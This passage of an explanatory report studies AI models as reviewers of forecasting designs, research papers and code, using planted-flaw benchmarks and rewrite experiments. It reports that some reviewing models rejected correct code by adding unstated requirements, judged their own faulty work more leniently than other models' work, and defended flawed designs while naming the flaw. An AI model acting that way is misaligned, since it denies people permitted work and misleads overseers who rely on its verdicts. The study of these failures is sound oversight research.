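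The FactorForge audit is the closest documented case. In March 2026 the developer gave a language model a published article on seven common mistakes in machine learning for trading and asked how the system compared. One of the audit's ten findings was that the system had no way to measure how well actual results matched its projections. The developer counted this among the failures that corresponded to the article's list. It was still the most important unfinished problem after a weekend of repairs.

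This shows that a model with a checklist can find such a gap. It is unclear from the account how often a model would do so, or whether this one would have found the gap without the article. The auditing model is also unidentified and may have helped build the system, and the projections were of investment results, not necessarily probabilities. Nobody describes a review in The Signal's case. The agent built its scoring system on request and, according to the post, probably would not have built it otherwise.

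No published experiment appears to have deliberately left calibration tracking out of a system to test whether an AI reviewer notices, so it has not been shown that AI reviewers reliably detect this flaw. It is not among the eight kinds of flaw in Ulesov's backtests or the eight in Ebadian's experiment designs. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests whether models find errors in scientific papers, but it covers only errors with a definite location and explicitly excludes missing controls.

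An experiment could take designs for forecasting systems with complete calibration tracking, remove the outcome record from some copies, and give both versions to reviewers with and without a checklist. The complete copies are necessary because a reviewer that asks for calibration tracking in every report would find every planted gap without distinguishing complete designs from incomplete ones. Some copies should keep the outcome record but let later forecasts overwrite the original ones, as happened at World Monitor, to test whether reviewers check how the tracking works or only whether the design mentions it.

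## Optimistic assumptions and unsound tests

A design can include complete calibration tracking and still overstate how well the system will work. An optimistic assumption is an unstated or untested condition that must hold for the system to work as well as claimed. One such assumption in the delivery service's design is that suppliers are independent of one another.

Suppose a factory buys the same part from three suppliers, and each of them is late in 10% of weeks. The design claims that the factory will hardly ever run out, because all three are hardly ever late together. If their delays are independent, all three are late in

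0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of weeks, about once in 19 years. But suppose all three ship through one port, which closes in one week in twenty and delays them all. They are then late together in at least 5% of weeks. That is two or three times a year, and fifty times as often as the design claims.

The 10% for each supplier can still be correct. Closures make each supplier late in 5% of all weeks, and ordinary delays account for the other 5%. Ordinary delays therefore affect each supplier in 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%, of the weeks when the port is open. If those delays are independent, all three suppliers are late together in

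0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

of weeks. Calibration tracking of single deliveries would not reveal the problem, because deliveries with a 10% forecast would indeed be late 10% of the time. The error shows only in how often the late deliveries coincide.

A contradiction, such as the one between the two timeouts, is visible in the design document itself. An optimistic assumption may not be, because the design's description of the suppliers can be consistent and still overlook that port closures delay all three. The design may not mention the port at all. An optimistic assumption also differs from an accepted risk. If the purchasing manager knows about the delays and decides that more backup stock would cost too much, the weakness is deliberate. A reviewer who sees only the design cannot tell this from an oversight unless the builder wrote the decision down.

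Testing does not always expose the assumption either. Suppose the team tries the service for ten weeks and the factory never runs out. If each week has a 5% chance of a closure, independent of the other weeks, the chance of no closure in ten weeks is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A test is unsound when a good result does not support the claim being tested, and a trial without a closure would probably go well whether or not the claim about the three suppliers was true.

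Ebadian and colleagues sorted the flaws in machine-learning experiments into eight types. Six of them apply easily to the delivery service. The examples are invented.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | Something else changes along with the thing under test | The factory starts using the service in the same month as it switches to a more punctual carrier |
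| Blocked mechanism | The test leaves out the situation in which the feature matters | A trial of the backup-stock rule contains no port closure |
| Measurement mismatch | The measure does not match the claim | The claim is that the factory runs out less often, but the team counts correct forecasts |
| Unfair comparison | One side has an advantage | The team tunes the service on its own deliveries and compares it with a carrier's untuned estimate |
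| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | A formula's conditions do not hold | The design multiplies the delay rates of suppliers that share a port |
| Data leakage | The method uses information it should not have | The test forecasts use shipping updates from after the order date |

### A sound design and a flawed copy

In October 2026, Ebadian and colleagues published *Tampered ML*, a set of 1,858 pairs of experiment designs for measuring whether models recognise such flaws. They started from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or special mention. Models extracted experimental details from these papers and wrote them up as proposals. For each proposal, a model then planned one flaw and made a small edit to introduce it. The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of the text, or roughly 20 words.

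Further checks removed pairs in which the edit matched another experiment in the same paper, would not change what a researcher did, could not be recognised as a flaw from the text alone, or was easy to spot because of odd wording. The original can have other flaws, as long as it is sounder than its copy on the point that changed.

Each model chose the sounder of the two designs twice, first with the original on top and then with the copy on top. It got credit only if it chose the original both times, so a model that always picked the top design would score zero and random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 did about as well but declined to answer on 7.8% of the pairs.

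Some models' choices depended heavily on the order of the two designs. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 43% of pairs. On 871 pairs, nearly half the set, it chose the original in one order and the flawed copy in the other. When a model chose correctly in only one order, it was usually the one with the original first. This pattern rarely came just from a habit of picking the first design. Another model checked the reasoning behind Opus 4.6's correct choices and found that Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92% of them, so it could see the flaw and still prefer the flawed design when the order changed.

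A reviewer of a real system has no sound copy to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues came closer to this by having models score each design on its own three times, from 0 to 100. A model succeeded on a pair if it gave the original the higher average score, and a tie counted as half a success. Opus 5 had the best result, succeeding on 68.8% of 1,000 pairs.

That figure should be compared with the results from single presentations of the pair, where the two best models were right 86% to 88% of the time. It is not directly comparable with 77.9%, because guessing now scores 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when it scored designs separately. A success here means only that the flawed design got a lower score. The model might not have rejected it or named the flaw in a way that would help the builder.

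#### Easy pairs and doubtful pairs

The team removed pairs that a panel of models had already solved in both orders, so the remaining pairs are harder than average and make the models look worse than they would on an ordinary sample.

Some of the remaining "flaws" are not real flaws either. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one person to a pair, and judged 166 of them valid. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had failed. Reviewers judged valid 52 of the 79 pairs that three of the strongest models had all failed, and 38 of the 41 on which all three had succeeded. After weighting each group by its share of the full set, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of all pairs are valid (95% interval 81% to 91%).

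About one pair in seven therefore has no clear right answer, and some of Opus 5's failures are probably reasonable judgements on bad pairs. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but saw the new version as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. Before they learned which design was the original, the reviewers preferred the original in only 59% of the pairs. This suggests that the flaws are not obvious to trained people either, though it is not a fair measure of human ability because the sample was unusually hard and people could also answer "unclear".

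Other features make the task easier than a real review. Each design has a single planted flaw and comes from a clearly written paper, while a real design may have several weaknesses that affect one another. The researchers therefore regard their accuracy figures as optimistic.

### How models defend a flawed design

The researchers also read the models' reasoning in cases where a model chose the flawed design. In many of these cases, the model had mentioned the flaw.

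One recurring mistake was to assume that a conventional method was valid. In a pair of designs about reinforcement learning, a model credited the flawed design for following common practice and marked the sound one down for being less standard. A reviewer of the delivery service could make the same mistake by approving the multiplication of delay rates because textbooks teach it, even though that rule is correct only for independent events.

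Models also mistook detail for rigour. One preferred a design that disclosed a small leak of information because disclosure was better than an unspecified procedure, but disclosing the leak does not repair it. Even if the delivery design included a detailed explanation of how to estimate each supplier's delay rate to three decimal places, the estimate for all three together would still be wrong by a factor of fifty.

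Sometimes a model repeated the design's justification as if it were evidence. For example, the justification for the delivery design might be that the suppliers are separate companies, so their delays are unrelated. A reviewer that repeats this hasn't checked whether the delays are related, and they could be if the companies use the same port.

For anyone reading a review, the most worrying mistake a reviewer can make is to name a flaw but give it too little weight. A model would criticise both designs in a pair without working out which criticism decided between them. In one pair, a model objected to leaving failed cases out of a success rate when it saw the designs in one order, and praised the same choice when it saw them in the other. In a review of the delivery service, "delays may be correlated" could appear eleventh in a list of fourteen remarks, between minor ones about a variable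 name and missing units. That would count as a hit in a study of recall, but the builder might well ignore it.

This part of the study is qualitative, and a model's stated reasoning need not be what produced its choice. But a controlled test of complete reviews found a similar insensitivity to serious flaws. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, took nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing and broke the link between the evidence and the claims. They made three kinds of edit:

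- They changed a finding so that the conclusions no longer supported it, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or removing a condition.
- They added a result to a conclusion that the experiments had never produced. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the altered version also claimed a gain of 7%.
- They weakened or reversed a result but left the conclusion as it was.

They then compared automatic reviews of the original and altered papers by overall score, share of positive statements and number of comments about soundness. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. The comparison measures average changes, so an individual review may still have mentioned the planted flaw. The systems also date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, a developer who relied on the score would have had no warning that the claims went beyond the evidence.

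### Telling the reviewer what to look for

Ebadian and colleagues tested several kinds of help on 896 pairs of designs that at least one of three strong models had failed. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design in each pair contained a deliberate flaw improved their choices. Naming the type of flaw, such as an unfair comparison, produced the largest further gain for both.

The models could evidently recognise many of these flaws once told what to look for. Part of the difficulty was the open question "Which design is sounder?", which lets a model weigh a fatal flaw against a tidy description.

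In practice nobody knows in advance that a design is flawed, or how. A reviewer that believes a flaw must exist may invent one. This experiment could not measure that, because one design in every pair was flawed. Ulesov's reviewer of trading backtests flagged nearly every clean program until it had a list of possible flaws. A team can use such a list without claiming that anything is wrong, by asking, for example, whether the comparison is fair and whether the test includes the conditions that matter.

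The researchers also tried a form of help that needed no such claim, giving the models separate critiques of each design with the objections sorted into critical, notable and minor. The critiques also improved the models' choices, more for Opus 4.7 than for Gemini. Sorting objections by severity directly addresses the problem of how much weight to give each one, although somebody still has to sort them correctly.

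More reasoning helped every model tested at several reasoning settings, but with diminishing returns. Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their highest, so using a stronger model as the reviewer helped more than having a weaker one reason for longer.

### Six models and one leaking dataset

A case from April 2026 looks much more encouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six models a paper published in 2021 on recognising human gestures from a drone. The paper reported about 99% accuracy on ten gestures. All its data came from six members of one laboratory, with 90% used for training and 10% for testing.

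The paper did not describe a split by person. If the split was random across individual video frames, the same people appeared in both the training and test sets, often in nearly identical frames. A model could then do well by learning how those six people move, and the 99% would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a stranger in need of rescue. Keeping each person's data in only one set would have avoided this.

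All six models, each from a different developer, reached that diagnosis. They worked separately and were not shown Varga's own criticism. They also pointed out that accuracy on the training and test data rose at almost the same rate, and that the system almost never mistook one gesture for another, which is unusual when the gestures come from people who move differently.

But Varga asked the models whether the procedure was free from data leakage and directed them to the evaluation method, the table of misclassifications and the learning curves. This is the kind of hint that helped most in the experiment on paired designs. Varga also gave them no sound paper for comparison, so the case cannot show whether they would have reported leakage in any paper with high accuracy. And because models' errors are correlated, six matching answers are weaker evidence than six independent ones.

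The answers differed more on a less familiar detail. The paper said that its authors had kept the version with the highest test accuracy, which means they had used the test data to choose the system they were testing. Only GLM-5 pointed this out. Three answers also each gave a different size for the dataset, so at least two were wrong about the size, though their diagnosis was correct.

Varga warns that models rely on patterns from existing literature and may miss new or subtle errors. Leakage between people, however, is a well-known error with standard warning signs and a standard remedy.

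### Errors in whole papers

Reviewers do much worse when they have to find an unspecified error in a complete paper. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a dataset of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91.

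As in planted-defect studies, the precision figure is best read as a minimum, because any criticism outside the list counted as a false alarm even if it was correct. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) records at least one real error outside the list, though Son and colleagues considered such errors very unlikely.

SPOT also contains few errors that resemble an optimistic assumption. The largest groups are 37 faulty equations or proofs and 27 duplicated images, while only two errors concern the setup of an experiment. Over four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and none of the duplicated images, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of errors. The models tested date from spring 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

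For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models insert 713 errors into machine-learning conference papers, each error meant to undermine one of the paper's main claims. The models that inserted the errors classified 361 of them, just over half, as errors in assumptions. Reviewing models could return up to ten passages per paper. GPT-5, the best of the five reviewers, included a passage with the error in 39.1% of cases, and its top passage contained the error in 9.0%. The researchers do not report separate detection rates for errors in assumptions.

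These low rates partly result from how the team chose the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 inserted them, and after each insertion a fresh session of the same model tried to find the error. The team discarded any error that the session found. GPT-5's errors went through much stricter filtering, and only about 5% of them reached the pool from which the team drew the final set.

PaperAudit-Bench, a 2026 benchmark from Tu and colleagues, also inserts errors into long machine-learning papers, according to Ebadian and colleagues. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* includes the benchmark's reviewing method in its comparison, but it tests only for faults such as wrong numbers, unsupported citations and internal inconsistencies. Another tool in that comparison reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, so it could miss a condition stated later.

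### Assumptions that both models learned as normal

People often expect a second model to question the builder's assumptions. *FLAWS* partly tests this, because it kept only errors that a fresh session of the model that inserted them had missed. The table gives the share of these errors that each reviewing model found with up to ten passages.

| Reviewing model | Errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted and missed | Errors that GPT-5 inserted and missed |
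|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% |

A second model found many errors that the first had missed. GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors Gemini had missed, while another attempt by Gemini found 23.4%. But another attempt by GPT-5 found more of GPT-5's own missed errors than any other model did, so in this experiment the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model. GPT-5 typically returned twice as many passages as Gemini, which gave it more chances, but it also led when only the first three passages counted. The second attempts used a different file format and looser matching than the filter, so some of these gains may come from the method rather than better reading.

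Litvak's psychology papers give more support to using different models. The general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 planted errors, compared with 71 for the best single system. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors. But the general-purpose models also produced more than 3,000 unchecked comments on ten papers.

All 11 systems, including two commercial ones, missed the same seven errors. For one of these, Litvak had deleted the preregistration information (preregistration is a public plan made before the study) and a statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without that information, a reader has to assume that the authors did not try several analyses and publish the best one.

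None of these experiments deliberately planted an assumption that is standard in its field but wrong in the case at hand. Xi and colleagues found that many of the errors their filters had removed contradicted well-known principles. Models are evidently good at noticing departures from what the literature recommends. But knowing the literature can mislead them when the usual choice is flawed, as happened with the design that followed common practice in reinforcement learning.

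The gesture paper suggests that a common assumption can still attract criticism. DeepSeek's answer described random splits as a frequent flaw in such papers, but researchers have also written a great deal about why these splits are wrong, and the models could draw on that criticism. A second model is therefore more likely to flag a common assumption if its training data includes the objection to it. If both models were trained only on examples of the practice, using a different model as the reviewer may make no difference.

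There is little direct evidence for that last point. The evidence that models fail to question convention comes from single models judging prepared designs, not from one model reviewing another's work, and no one has counted how often two models share this failure. An experiment could give reviewers two versions of the delivery design, one with three suppliers at the same port and one with suppliers in different regions. A useful reviewer would object much more strongly to multiplying the delay rates when the suppliers share a port. If it objected equally to both versions, it would only be repeating a general warning about independence.

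For the delivery service, the factory can check whether supplier delays are independent without relying on either model's opinion, by counting the weeks in its own records when all three suppliers were late. Over 100 weeks, independent delays would produce an average of 0.1 such weeks, while delays at the shared port would produce about five.

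## Findings, verdicts and rewrites

A reviewing model that is good at finding flaws can still be poor at judging a whole system or changing it safely. It could list the suppliers' shared port among its findings on the delivery design and still approve the design, or it could reject the design over a timeout that is correct. It could also correct the supplier calculation but delete the log of outcomes in the same rewrite.

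### Findings and false alarms

CriticGPT, the reviewer that OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model in 2024, already showed the tension between finding more flaws and inventing more. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rank several critiques of the same code and trained a second model to predict those rankings. They then trained CriticGPT further to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

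The contractors also wrote their own reviews. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but CriticGPT and ChatGPT, the latter given only a prompt, both caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and they expect that some people could beat the models. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

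CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques covered more of the real bugs, but they were also more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints. The team therefore had the model search through 28 candidates for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but invent more. The standard setting produced critiques of about four passages.

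Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones, so they probably helped mainly by removing false alarms.

Giving a reviewer more information can ease the tension between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the changed lines of code with one that could read the whole codebase and run programs. The second caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. More reasoning time also helped, mostly by reducing false alarms, because even a little was enough to catch a large share of the known serious bugs.

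The number of false alarms a team can tolerate depends on who reads the findings. When OpenAI uses automatic checks to train a code-writing model, it accepts an over-sensitive checker because a missed error matters more there than a false alarm. Developers tolerate fewer false alarms, so OpenAI separately trains the reviewer it ships to them.

In use, that reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex. Developers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. These are the company's own figures, and they measure precision only loosely, because a developer may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one.

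### How serious the false alarms are

False alarms would matter less if they concerned only small things, and *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that they did. It compared five automated reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 machine-learning papers. A judging model extracted the criticisms from each review, discarded those the paper did not support, and sorted the rest into critical and minor flaws. The valid criticisms from all the reviews formed the list of known flaws.

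The most thorough system, Reviewer2, found 64.4% of the critical flaws on this list, while the human reviewers found 31.1%. The judge classed about 3.6% of Reviewer2's criticisms as invented, compared with 16.2% for CycleReviewer, the least reliable system. All of the invented flaws were minor.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the judge, not the reviewers, rated severity. A judge that has just rejected a flaw as not real may be unlikely to rate it critical. When experienced researchers rated a sample of the same criticisms, they agreed with the judge on whether a flaw was real 78.2% of the time. Their agreement with the judge on severity was only fair, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

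Someone reading a review has only the reviewer's severity label to judge a finding by. In his experiment on planted errors, Song compared how often reviewers called a finding critical or major when it matched a planted error and when it did not.

| Reviewers | Findings that matched a planted error | Share labelled critical or major | Findings that matched nothing | Share labelled critical or major |
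|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models other than the builder | 771 | 70.0% | 1,988 | 54.7% |
| The builder's own model | 374 | 54.5% | 1,106 | 28.2% |

A developer who read only the findings that the other models labelled critical or major would see about 540 matches and 1,087 other findings. Precision would be 33%, compared with 28% for the full list, but the developer would skip 30% of the matches. The labels from the builder's own model separate matches from other findings better. Filtering by them would raise precision from 25% to about 40%, but the developer would skip 45% of the matches. The advantage may reflect the experiment's design, since the builder's model also created the planted errors.

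Severity labels are a poor guide to which findings to check first, although some of the unmatched findings may be real flaws that nobody planted and could deserve a high label.

Of the 1,995 false alarms from models other than the builder, Song attributed 187 (9.4%) to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. For example, if the delivery service calls a function added in a software release that the reviewer's training data did not cover, the reviewer might report that the function does not exist.

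Such errors are a side effect of using a model with different training data, but that difference is also the reason to expect it to notice different flaws. Checking the documentation easily settles these errors. However, the other 90% of the false alarms had no such explanation, and Song sorted the alarms by keyword without checking the result by hand.

### Verdicts on finished work

A reviewer can produce many valid findings and still judge poorly whether the work as a whole is good enough. Phan and colleagues compared their scores for papers that conferences had accepted and rejected. The human reviews differed significantly between the two groups in novelty, in both kinds of flaw and in how well they put serious problems first. Among the five automated systems, only one measure for one system differed significantly. Part of this contrast arises because the conferences based their decisions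 on human reviews. Still, an author would have learned little from the automated scores about whether a paper was ready.

The largest test of verdicts on code is Cuadron and Gupta's *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gave ten coding models chains of 20 requests on real open-source Python projects. Each model worked alone, in a fresh session for each request, and submitted its work when it judged it finished. Hidden tests then checked whether the work was correct, but the model never received the result and moved on to the next request either way.

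For the review experiment, the researchers took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten builders and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request from another attempt by the same builder. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations. On average, their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The models failed in two opposite ways:

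- Seven of them were lenient: the four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3. They accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations.
- The three GPT models were strict. They rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations, and they still accepted 40% to 55% of the wrong ones.

Across the pairs, the verdicts depended little on whether a version was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, rejecting the wrong version and accepting the correct one in 18.8% of pairs. GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 3.7%.

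Lack of time or tools does not explain the result. Each reviewer worked in a fresh copy of the project, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes for running programs. In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewer wrote tests that ran and exercised the code, but these tests rarely caught the fault. Even Opus 5.5 wrote tests that the wrong version failed and the correct one passed for only 12.8% of the pairs.

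#### Why these faults were hard to see

The builders had submitted the wrong implementations as complete, usually after their own tests had passed, so the reviewers saw only mistakes that the builders had not noticed. These implementations were therefore not a random sample of bad code, and a model that seems useless at reviewing them might do much better on a rough draft.

The selection does resemble the real job, though, because a team usually asks for a second review after the builder has reported the work done. If the reviewer misreads the request the same way the builder did, its tests will pass too.

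Hidden tests are also an imperfect standard of correctness. Language models wrote the description of each request from those tests, other models checked it, and no person had yet reviewed it. An implementation could follow a reasonable reading of an ambiguous description and still fail the tests. But the same builder had passed these tests on another attempt, so every request could be met. Cuadron and Gupta limit their conclusion to reviewers who have the same information as those in this experiment.

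#### Strictness and the builder's identity

The strict reviewers judged their own work much more leniently, even though the researchers had removed everything that identified the builder. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'.

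GPT reviewers rejected far more of another model's code than of their own, whether the code was faulty or sound. For these models, reviewing another model's work mainly raised the number of rejections and did little to separate faulty code from sound code.

### What a rejection is worth

Half of the items in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were wrong. The share is lower in most projects, so a rejection there is less likely to be correct, even if the reviewer's error rates are the same.

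Suppose a builder submits 100 changes, of which 20 are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 65% of the wrong changes and 50% of the correct ones. It rejects 13 of the 20 wrong changes and 40 of the 80 correct ones. Only 13 of its 53 rejections are right, or about 25%. In general, if b is the share of changes that are wrong, r the share of wrong changes that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of correct changes that it rejects, then the share of rejections that are right is

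b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When r equals f, this reduces to b. The reviewer then rejects wrong and correct work equally often, so a rejection is no evidence of whether the work is wrong.

Twenty wrong changes in 100 is realistic, because the ten models in Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment failed 16% to 34% of their requests. The table applies the measured rates of four reviewers to the same 100 changes and includes the invented reviewer for comparison.

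| Reviewer | Changes rejected | Share of rejections that are right | Share of accepted changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 53 | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 42 | 21% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 42% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4 or 5 | 50% | 19% |

Without any review, 20% of the changes would be wrong. The share is the same among the changes GPT-6 Astra accepts and those it rejects. Rejections from the two Claude models are worth checking, because about half are right and there are few of them. Their approvals are almost no evidence that a change is correct. A change that Opus 5.5 has accepted still has a 17% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% before review.

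Approval is the verdict people are most likely to rely on. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. The same risk exists when a reviewer gives no formal verdict, since a developer will probably take a lack of comments as approval.

### How a request for reasons changes the verdict

Strictness also depends on how the team words its request. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested this on more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. Five models judged whether each solution met the written requirement, without running it. Of the three sets of instructions they were given, one asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

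GPT-4o's results on one set of tasks, HumanEval, show the pattern most clearly.

| GPT-4o had to give | Correct solutions rejected | Faulty solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Yes or no, with an explanation | 58.5% | 0% |
| Yes or no, with an explanation and a fix | 73.2% | 0% |

The instructions asked GPT-4o for a yes or no before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not have made it abandon a sound judgement. Knowing that it would have to explain and repair a fault was apparently enough to make it report one. In a batch of 100 solutions, 20 of them faulty, the simple question would miss half a faulty solution on average. The fullest instructions would catch all 20 but wrongly reject 38 more correct solutions than the simple question would.

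Other models reacted less. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false rejection rate on the same tasks rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 25.6% to 34.1%. Mistral Small became more lenient when it had to explain its answer and stricter only when it also had to supply a fix. All of these models are old.

The researchers also sorted the reasons models gave for rejecting correct code. In some cases a model added an unstated requirement or cited an extreme input that the task did not mention. In others it predicted a crash without evidence or treated slow code as incorrect.

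Some of these complaints would be useful as findings. If the delivery specification did not mention a stale data feed, a reviewer that flagged the possibility would be "overthinking" an edge case by this experiment's standards. Rejecting the service for that reason would be the wrong verdict on whether it meets its specification, but the complaint would still expose a real gap in the design.

The faulty solutions in this experiment were also far easier to catch than those in Cuadron and Gupta's. With the simple question, GPT-4o rejected nearly all of the faulty solutions on HumanEval. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrongly rejected between a quarter and three fifths of the correct solutions, depending on the tasks and instructions, while the newer Claude models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment wrongly rejected fewer than 8%. Strictness can therefore vary within a model family, and a team that relies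 on verdicts has to measure the error rates for its own reviewer, instructions and kind of work.

The paper proposes using a reviewer's corrected version of a program as evidence for its decision to reject the original. A computer can run both versions on the same tests, and the rejection becomes more credible if the original fails where the correction passes. This works only where tests exist or someone can write them, so it can't be used on a design that hasn't been built.

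### Rewrites

A rewrite puts the reviewer's judgement directly into the code, so a false alarm can introduce a new fault. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured how often this happens with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex tool. One model wrote a solution to a programming-contest problem. The reviewer then read the problem and the draft and returned a final program without running any code. Hidden tests checked the draft and the final program on 116 problems of medium or high difficulty.

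| Builder | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Final programs that passed | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude's review raised the pass rate of Codex's drafts by 18 points, while Codex's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts by almost nine. Both changes are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the drop only narrowly is (p = 0.046). The final pass rates of the two mixed arrangements do not differ significantly (p = 0.14).

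In one of the breakages, Claude had written a working solution, but Codex discarded its central data structure and wrote a new program around a different one. The new program failed. In another case, Codex deleted a check from its own passing draft that had protected it against an unusual input. Xiang and colleagues had the impression that Codex tended to start again when it was uncertain, while Claude tended to repair one part and keep the rest, but they did not count how often each happened.

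#### Criticism or a fresh solution

These results do not show which model is the better critic, because the reviewer's only output was a complete program, which could be a repaired draft or a new solution.

A simple calculation shows how much of the result fresh solutions alone could produce. Suppose the reviewer finds no faults at all. It replaces a random share q of the drafts with its own solutions and leaves the others alone. If d is the pass rate of the drafts and s is the reviewer's pass rate when it works alone, the final pass rate is

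(1 − q) × d + q × s

Claude alone passes 91.4% and Codex alone passes 71.6%. If Claude replaced 91% of Codex's drafts with its own, the pass rate would be 89.7%, exactly what the experiment found. If Codex replaced 43% of Claude's drafts, the pass rate would be about 82.8%, also as observed. The pass rate rose when Claude reviewed Codex and fell when Codex reviewed Claude, as one would expect if a stronger and a weaker programmer sometimes overwrote each other's work.

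This account does not fit Codex's review of its own drafts. There d and s are equal, so random replacement would have left the pass rate at 71.6%. The rate rose to 84.5%, so Codex must have kept good drafts more often than bad ones or made real repairs. But at least one of Claude's 26 fixes involved no insight into the program, since it only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading Codex's answer.

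For someone choosing between the two models, the comparison with Claude working alone matters most. Claude alone passed 106 problems at $0.23 each, while Codex drafts with a Claude review passed 104 at $0.44 each, so the review was valuable only if Codex had to write the draft.

#### When a rewrite does more harm than good

A reviewer that rewrites drafts raises the pass rate only if it fixes more drafts than it breaks, which is harder when few drafts are faulty. Of Claude's 116 drafts, 106 passed and ten failed. Claude broke 6% of the sound drafts it received from Codex. A reviewer that broke 6% of Claude's 106 sound drafts would break about 6.4 of them on average, so it would have to fix about 64% of the ten faulty ones to break even.

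Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene, and to write a new program only if it decides to. Nobody has tested this change yet. It would at least separate the verdict from the rewrite, so that a later study could tell a mistaken rejection from a failed repair. The results also come from one run on 116 self-contained problems with two models. On a larger system, a complete rewrite would be harder to produce and check.

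Another option is to send the criticism back to the builder. Cuadron and Gupta tried this with rejections that were correct because they were based on the hidden tests. A builder that had submitted faulty work was told only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair it. The share of chains that ended with all tests passing rose from 51% to 59% on average. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

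False rejections rarely led the builders to break correct work. In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra at random that correct work had failed, and in about 98% of these cases the work still passed after the unnecessary repair. Codex, by contrast, broke 12% of Claude's passing drafts when it rewrote them. The gap is only suggestive because the tasks and models differ, but a builder that can run its own tests can discover that nothing was wrong.

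A specific finding also helped the builders more than a bare rejection. Telling GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 once which tests had failed led to about as many repairs as telling them three times only that verification had failed. After eight rounds of the less specific message, more than 40% of the faults remained.

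## Estimating what a review missed

When a review doesn't mention a flaw the team was worried about, that is reassuring only if the reviewer would probably have reported the flaw had it been there.

### What a silent review shows

Suppose the purchasing manager and the builder agreed that the delivery service would store every delivery's outcome. There is a 50% chance that the builder left this decision out of the design. The reviewer reads only the design and finds 62.4% of such omissions, as Farrag's document-only reviewer did. For simplicity, assume that it never reports an omission that isn't there.

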